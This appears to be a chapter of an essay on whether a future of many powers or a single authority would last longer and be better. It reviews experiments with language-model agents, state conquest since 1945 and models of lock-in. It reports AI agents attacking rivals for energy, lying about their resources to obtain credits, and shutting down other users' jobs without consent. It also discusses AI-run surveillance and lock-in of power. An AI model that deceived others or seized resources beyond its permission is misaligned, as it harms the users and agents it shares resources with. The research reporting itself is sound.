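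### Language models that can rob one another

Agents built on language models can also make promises, threats and laws. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two such agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Even standing still used one unit per step, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Either agent could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy.

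GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so the exact rates are unreliable. GPT-4o's sensitivity to a small change in wording is a larger problem for prediction, because formal models usually give agents fixed preferences, and these systems may not have them.

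In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents running on GPT-3.5 some land and a little food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or donate something, though none ever donated. The victim of a robbery could resist or submit to the robber in exchange for protection. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, in one case on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39 percent of all actions before there was a single ruler to 4 percent afterwards, while farming rose from 48 to 74 percent.

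This result resembles Hobbes's story in large part because of the experiment's rules. Submission was permanent, and anyone who submitted brought along all their own subordinates. The number of independent agents could therefore only fall, as in the basic version of the conquest model. Subordinates also weren't allowed to resist their superiors, so some of the fall in violence was automatic. GPT-3.5 had also almost certainly learned Hobbes's story from its training text.

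Superior strength can't explain why the agents came under one ruler. Dai and colleagues set the odds of each fight with a version of Hirshleifer's difference formula that gave strength little weight, so an agent well above average in strength had only about a 60 percent chance of beating one equally far below average. Memory mattered more. When agents could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to come under one ruler, because they kept forgetting what they had lost by resisting.

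*MASS* (2026) varied decisiveness (m) in a simulated society without a state. Leaders began to emerge at m = 0.86, and their position became stable above 0.97. The second threshold is close to 1, the value at which anarchy breaks down in Hirshleifer's formula for steady holdings, although the two thresholds measure different things.

### Five small societies

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a much richer simulation for 15 days. Ten agents lived in a town with more than 40 locations and had to get enough energy to stay alive. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents could commit all three. They could also vote on laws, punishments and the use of shared resources. Four versions of the town each used a different language model, and a fifth mixed all four.

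| Model | Agents alive at the end | Share of actions that were thefts, assaults or arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% |
| All four mixed | 3 | 4.2% for Gemini agents, 0.5% or less for the others |

These results come from one run per town, but Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs ended in broadly the same way. Of the five towns, the Gemini town is the closest to a world where agents never stop taking resources from one another. Its agents committed crimes at a nearly steady rate for all 15 days, yet none of them died. The Grok town had a similar crime rate, but all its agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but failed to work together, and they died too.

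The same rules and starting resources therefore led to lasting peace, lasting crime or extinction, depending on which model the agents used. Theories of conflict based only on resources, technology and the odds of winning would not predict these differences. The Claude agents were less honest than their crime record suggests, though. In 18 confirmed cases, one of them asked others for credits by claiming to have none left when it still had some, and a treaty against force wouldn't prevent that kind of deception.

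In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the crimes, but the others didn't learn to attack, unlike the moderates in Vanderschraaf's model. The three Grok agents committed crimes about a tenth as often as Grok agents living only with each other, while the Claude agents committed a handful, up from none when they lived only with each other. Crime eventually levelled off, but most of the agents died during the run, so there were fewer left to commit crimes or suffer them.

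Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models rather than the most capable ones. More capable agents might be better at keeping the peace or at robbing one another. Companies had also trained all four models to behave acceptably towards people, and agents that had evolved under competition for thousands of years might have very different values.

### What happens when one agent has more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four language-model agents a shared pool of 120 dollars. Whatever they left in the pool at the end of a round doubled, up to a maximum of 120, but the pool collapsed if less than 12 remained. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained in the pool. In one version, three "peasants" could each take up to 30, and a "king" then saw what they had done and could take everything that remained.

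A king who looks ahead should leave most of what the peasants don't take. Suppose the peasants take 15 each, which leaves 75. The king can take all 75 and earn 25 once, or take 15 and earn 20. If he takes 15, the remaining 60 doubles back to 120, and he can earn another 20 in the next round. With that restraint, he would earn at least 240 over twelve rounds. Thompson expects a patient thief to reason the same way.

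Most of the models did not act in line with this argument. Borah reports detailed results for six of them, with five runs each. When all four agents had equal power, five of the six models kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o did so every time. The reasoning model o3 did so in two of its five runs, and the other four models never did. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 percent of what the peasants had left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately.

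Thompson expects AIs to be patient, but these results suggest that they won't automatically be. The results are weaker evidence about newer systems, since some of the models tested date from 2024. In successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient thief would if he knew when the game would end. A king who expected to rule forever would have no last round in which to take more.

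### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used more recent models and more realistic tasks. It compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The agents in a team could message one another, but their users' requests competed for a shared resource. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement in each scenario.

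| What the users shared | One agent, Claude Opus 5 | Separate agents, Claude Opus 5 | One agent, Claude Sonnet 5 | Separate agents, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move. In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

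Theft was not the main reason for these gaps. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the order before reading a message that was already waiting.

However, GPT and Qwen agents took computing power from other users by shutting down or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with these takeovers usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without them. A takeover can increase total output if it moves computing power to a more important job. But these runs covered a single night, so the victims had no chance to respond by investing less. Assadi expects this drop in investment to be the main loss from insecure property.

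A few instructions could close the gap between teams and a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from any caller and finish each booking before ending the call, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the single agent without those instructions. In the computing budget task, adding a team leader also helped, and groups of four or eight did better than the single agent when their leader was told to rank jobs by value.

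Good coordination therefore doesn't always require a central authority, but somebody has to supply the shared rules. The researchers supplied them in these experiments, while independent powers would have to agree on their own. The users also shared each resource instead of owning separate parts of it, so these results apply more directly to a common resource, such as the sun's output, than to stars with separate owners.

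### Conquest between states since 1945

States are a test with far higher stakes, because no authority can reliably force the strongest of them to obey. Since 1945, no member of the United Nations has permanently lost its independence to a foreign conqueror. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out the next year. In ancient China, by contrast, Qin conquered all six of its main rivals.

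Some conquest continued. China took control of Tibet in the early 1950s, India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, and North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and later annexed them. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. In the terms used by Ordeshook and colleagues, the period has had a good deal of system stability but less resource stability, because UN members have survived but some have lost territory.

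The survival of states has several competing explanations. One is that governments have accepted a norm against conquest, which the UN Charter expresses. Another is that nuclear weapons have made major wars too dangerous. The United States has also protected many weaker states through its alliances. Conquest may also have become less profitable, because modern wealth depends more on skilled people and trade than on land.

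Kuwait's rescue fits the idea that bystanders will defend a victim to discourage further theft. But the coalition relied heavily on one very strong member, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Russia does have them, and when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but not their own armies. Mutual protection seems to work less well when the thief can destroy those who intervene.

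If American power was the main reason conquest became rare, the record is poor evidence about a world with no dominant power. If conquest became unprofitable because wealth now depends on people, it could become profitable again once machines do the work and owners mainly want matter and energy. A norm against conquest could survive both changes, but only if the new powers accepted it.

The period is also too short to rule out a low rate of conquest. Suppose that, under present conditions, conquerors would permanently eliminate an average of one UN member per century, at random times. The chance of seeing none eliminated in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would still be about 44 percent. At the same rate, about ten thousand states would disappear over a million years, if new ones kept replacing them.

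## How the long run differs between one authority and many owners

If conquerors eliminated one UN member per century, each of the 193 members would at first face a risk of only about 1 in 19,000 a year, but about half of them would be gone after 10,000 years. Over periods this long, how safe an arrangement looks at the start matters less than how often something undoes it. This applies to a singleton as well as to a world of many owners, though different things could undo each.

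### How long an early division matters

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) models how the effects of present actions fade. Someone acts today to put the world into a better state, and the effect lasts until an "exogenous nullifying event", after which the state of the world no longer depends on that action. For example, if the action saved humanity from extinction, a later war might destroy humanity anyway.

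If such events arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that an effect survives for t years is

e^(−rt)

The half-life of the effect, when this chance has fallen to 50 percent, is ln 2 / r.

Expropriation can be an event of this kind. Suppose a treaty divides the stars among many owners, and conquerors later seize stars at random. After a star's first seizure, the treaty no longer determines who owns it, so the formula also gives the share of stars whose ownership the treaty still determines.

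| Yearly chance that a star is seized | Half-life | Treaty still determines ownership after 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,930 years | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,300 years | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 years | 99% | 37% |

Who can conquer a star depends on who owned what before, whereas Tarsney assumes that nullifying events don't depend on the original action. If the treaty gave one power a slightly larger share, and that power used it to conquer everyone else, the seizures would magnify the treaty's effect instead of cancelling it. The formula therefore fits a world where powers keep taking resources from one another much better than one where resources consolidate.

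In the 2023 version of the paper, Tarsney adds that an action makes a lasting difference only if the alternative would have lasted too. Suppose an unfair division of the stars would have become fair within a century anyway. A treaty that made the division fair from the start would change only that century, even if the fair division lasted a billion years.

Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty makes lasting effects more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million per year. The average is about 1 in 2,000, and at that rate fewer than 1 percent of effects would survive for 10,000 years. But if the rate is 1 in a million, nearly all of them would survive, so the overall chance that an effect lasts that long is about 50 percent.

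Tarsney used the model to compare spending $1 million on cash for very poor people with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. Under cautious assumptions, and if humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing the risk does more expected good when r is below about 0.00018 a year, which means a half-life above roughly 3,800 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the half-life has to be above about 17 million years. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions than for preventing extinction, because reforms are easier to undo. A division of property is also easy to undo unless something protects it.

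### When the future is locked in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that some feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. They judge these probabilities as would an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, so a ruler's belief that an empire will last a thousand years doesn't by itself count as lock-in.

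They reject the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change, because it requires deciding whose power to change them matters. MacAskill points out that a ruler might be able to give up power and still never do it.

A world of many owners can also be locked in. For example, Finnveden and colleagues describe independent groups that send settlers in different directions, after which no authority can ever coordinate them all. That would rule out a singleton, but the owners might still lose their stars.

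### Why an AI-run authority could outlast earlier states

No state has lasted close to a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of collapse might not apply to an institution run by AI. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, whereas a single world authority would have no foreign rivals, except perhaps aliens. Leaders die and their successors want different things, but AI systems needn't age. Inventions change which values and forms of government succeed, but this would stop once everything important had been invented.

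Ageing may play only a small part in ending dictators' rule. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Rulers more often fall because soldiers or officials turn against them. An institution whose soldiers and officials were all loyal AI systems would remove that danger too, so the AI's loyalty matters more than its lifespan.

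Ordinary people could still rebel, but the institution could assign an AI system to watch each of them. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person around the clock would have cost almost $90,000 a year, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so universal surveillance might become affordable fairly soon. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

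Natural disasters are a minor threat by comparison. Ord puts the risk that one destroys civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. At a constant rate, that is about 1 in a million a year, or a half-life of roughly 700,000 years. An AI institution should be much better at surviving such disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The institution would have to leave Earth eventually, but the sun will not make the planet uninhabitable for complex life for another one to two billion years.

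Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by refusing to change at all. For trillions of years, they think stability is more likely than not to be possible if no aliens interfere. In models they cite, humanity's successors don't meet another civilisation for billions of years.

### How a singleton could still end

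A singleton could split as it spreads. An institution that covers only a few neighbouring stars can refer difficult questions to a central group of AI systems. Answers would take tens of thousands of years to cross a galaxy, so each region would have to interpret the founding goals for itself. Finnveden and colleagues warn that the regions could then acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. They suggest that every group of settlers carry an exact copy of the goals and an agreed procedure for settling differences when groups meet again. The procedure would help only if neither side had changed so much that it preferred to fight.

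A singleton made of copies of one person might split even sooner. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He suggests this regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could fight one another, because each would care about its own happiness. Copies of Stalin would also know how little they could trust one another. A singleton would be less likely to split if it were run by an AI system designed to pursue the same state of the world wherever it runs.

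A singleton's values could also drift even if its stored goals remained intact, because the concepts in those goals might stop fitting the world. Suppose its task is to protect every owner's property, and an owner makes a thousand copies of their own mind. Each copy might own all of the original's property, a thousandth of it, or none. If the founders never considered the question, the singleton could consult a stored copy of one founder, but another founder might have answered differently. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate almost all the drift it wanted to avoid, though they admit they can't identify every possible source.

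Rebels might also bring down a singleton by hacking it. Finnveden and colleagues call this their main uncertainty about military threats, because an attack on a highly centralised system could cause worldwide damage that wouldn't occur in a more divided world. Someone who finds a flaw in software that one institution uses everywhere might be able to take everything, but could rob only one owner if a hundred owners all used different software.

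These arguments assume that a singleton already exists. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), object that no institution in history has had the unchallenged military and economic dominance that the case for extreme durability requires. They add that democratic countries would have little reason to create one. This is a fair objection to predicting a singleton, but Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a lasting one is feasible. A singleton could also arise without anyone's agreement if one power gained a decisive lead in AI.

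### How much of the long run each would fill

A simple illustration shows how the chance of forming a singleton combines with the chance of losing it. Suppose the world is always in one of two states, with either many powers or a singleton, and each state has a constant yearly chance of turning into the other. These rates are invented. If an era of many powers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average. If a singleton has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking up each year, it lasts 100,000 years on average. The share of the long run that the world spends under a singleton is then

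100,000 / (100,000 + 1,000) = 99%

If the rates are the other way round, the share is 1 percent.

| Average length of an era of many powers | Average length of a singleton | Share of time under a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 99% |
| 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 1% |
| 200 years | 100 years | 33% |
| 200 years | 1 million years | 99.98% |

The last two rows use Alexander Wendt's guess, reported by Jebari and Adler, that a world state will exist within about 200 years. If such a state lasted only as long as the Aztec empire, the world would still have many powers most of the time. If AI made it last a million years, periods with many powers would be brief interruptions. How long singletons last therefore matters more here than whether Wendt is right about when the first one will form.

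The result changes if many powers can spread so far apart that nobody could ever unite them. Suppose that each year an era of many powers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a singleton and a 1 in 500 chance of this permanent dispersal, while a singleton still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking up. The world may spend a long time under one or more singletons, but because only dispersal is permanent, eventually the powers will disperse before another singleton can form. On average this takes about 50,000 years.

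A singleton could avoid this by settling all the space within reach before anyone else does. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut its group of galaxies off from the rest. If the singleton still ruled the group then, it would never face outside interference again. The universe could still contain many other singletons, since Bostrom allows them to coexist if they are too far apart to affect one another.

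Assuming a constant failure rate may also underestimate how long a singleton would last. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling and the government has a 10 percent chance of failing in each one, it has a 17 percent chance of surviving the first 17 periods, which cover 1.3 million years. If it had a 10 percent chance of failing in every decade instead, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1 in 30,000.

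### Whether present choices wash out

MacAskill argues that history could settle down after a long unpredictable period, as a roulette ball does. Sceptics say that the effects of present choices will fade because history has always kept changing, but he expects the main sources of change to disappear as people become able to live indefinitely, design their successors and make most of the inventions that are possible. If attack between stars also remained difficult, many owners could keep what they had without a single authority over them.

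Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This is a good reason to expect some kind of stability in the very long run, but we can't infer from it whether there will be one owner or many, or whether society will enter such a state soon.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, and that most of the reduction will come from events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with an even chance of each. A one-third reduction would be like learning enough to predict which it will be with 79 percent confidence instead of 50 percent. By this estimate, about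 two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100.

The figure is a personal judgement, and it depends on AI at least as capable as humans arriving soon and leading to very rapid technological progress. But MacAskill has a good reply to the view that only extinction has permanent effects. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation on Earth eventually. Even if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and a conflict over the first star systems could affect that too.

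A lasting effect may not matter much. Tarsney notes that a large interstellar civilisation might persist while its values and institutions shifted unpredictably between good and bad. If powers kept taking resources from one another, their number could stay much the same for a billion years while how they used the stars kept changing. Choosing such a world over a singleton would have a permanent effect, but nobody could predict whether that effect would be good.

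### Which future would be worth more

The clearest disadvantage of many owners is the waste their rivalry causes. Jebari and Adler note that world military spending was $2.4 trillion in 2023. Rivals can also do great damage without going to war. The Soviet Union built a weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Bostrom adds that a single authority, which he calls a singleton, could prevent a race to settle space that would burn up the resources the settlers wanted.

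Threats could do more harm than waste does. Suppose a power that can't win a war threatens to fill a star system with suffering minds unless its neighbour gives up territory. If the neighbour gives in, it loses the territory, and others may make similar threats. If it refuses and the power carries out the threat, the result is worse than if nobody had settled the system. A single authority would have no equals to threaten it.

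But a bad singleton puts "all the eggs" in one basket, in Bostrom's words. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. A singleton has no outside societies to make these remedies possible. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it for this reason.

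MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator would rarely have to answer moral criticism, and could design a population that sincerely approved of the regime. Everyone alive might then see the ruler as legitimate and have no wish to rebel.

Dictatorship also loses what MacAskill calls the gains from trade among different moral views. Suppose one group mainly wants to preserve the wilderness around Earth, and another wants to create as many happy lives as possible. They could agree to give the first group the solar system and the second the distant galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted. A dictator who shared only one of these aims would not need to offer the other group anything.

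To compare these risks, suppose a good singleton is worth 100, and many owners would use their resources equally well except for the share they lose to conflict. The table shows how high the chance of a singleton being good must be for it to be the better bet.

| Share that many owners lose to conflict | Chance needed if a bad singleton is worth 0 | Chance needed if a bad singleton is worth −100 |
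|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

If defence takes few resources and little is lost to conflict, creating a single authority is worth the risk only for someone almost certain that the authority will be good. The case for creating one is much stronger if fighting uses up half of everything. But this comparison overstates the value of having many owners if some of them would use their stars badly or carry out terrible threats, and understates it if trade among different moral views would produce more value than any single ruler could.

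### The case for a lasting liberal order

As an alternative to both dictatorship and anarchy, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government should continue into the far future, even with advanced AI and settlements across a large part of the reachable universe. They imagine a hierarchy of federations in which larger federations have looser rules. Some planets would mostly govern themselves, while very large regions would share only the basic rules needed for peaceful relations. This arrangement would be a democratic singleton if the top level could overrule every planet, and multipolar otherwise.

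Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill about who claims the stars first, because markets move resources to whoever can use them best and early leaders often lose their position. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but neither dominates world markets today, and a democratic government broke up Standard Oil. This is a good reason to doubt that the first owners would always control how people use the stars. But an owner who sells a star receives something valuable in return, so trade alone wouldn't erase a large early advantage in wealth.

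Democracy can also solve a version of the commitment problem. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor threaten to revolt. The rich offer to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich can withdraw the offer once the threat has passed. If the rich give everyone the vote, future majorities can set the taxes, which makes the promise credible. Separate powers can use this solution only if they share a government in which they can vote.

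If AI makes governments impossible to overthrow, the threat of revolt may disappear, and the rich would have less reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. Either could preserve the incentive to compromise. But a world where any citizen could build a weapon of mass destruction would have serious problems of its own.

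Democratic leaders also need the support of more people. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on staying in power. If that takes the support of 100 generals, each can receive $1 million. If it takes 5 million voters, each would get only $20, so the ruler does better to spend the money on roads, schools or research that benefit everyone. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this logic would fail in a much larger society.

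Their strongest argument for the very long run is that democracy can correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policy is best if they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The power to remove them matters more if rulers might live forever. This argument also answers part of the case for letting a small, well-meaning group seize power. In an invented example by Goldstein and Salib, the group has a 20 percent chance of achieving half of the best possible future, while a liberal society is certain to achieve 45 percent of it. Seizing power therefore yields only 10 percent on average, and the group would need a 90 percent chance of success to match the liberal society.

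If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win every election by making millions of copies that shared their views. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that serve only a particular person, capping the total share of AI votes, or limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce. They accept that many of these rules would have to be protected from repeal by ordinary majorities.

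A lasting liberal order would therefore need some lock-in too. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. An AI enforcer could protect elections and property rights while letting voters decide almost everything else. The founders would still have to choose who counts as a voter, and a mistake there could last as long as the institution.
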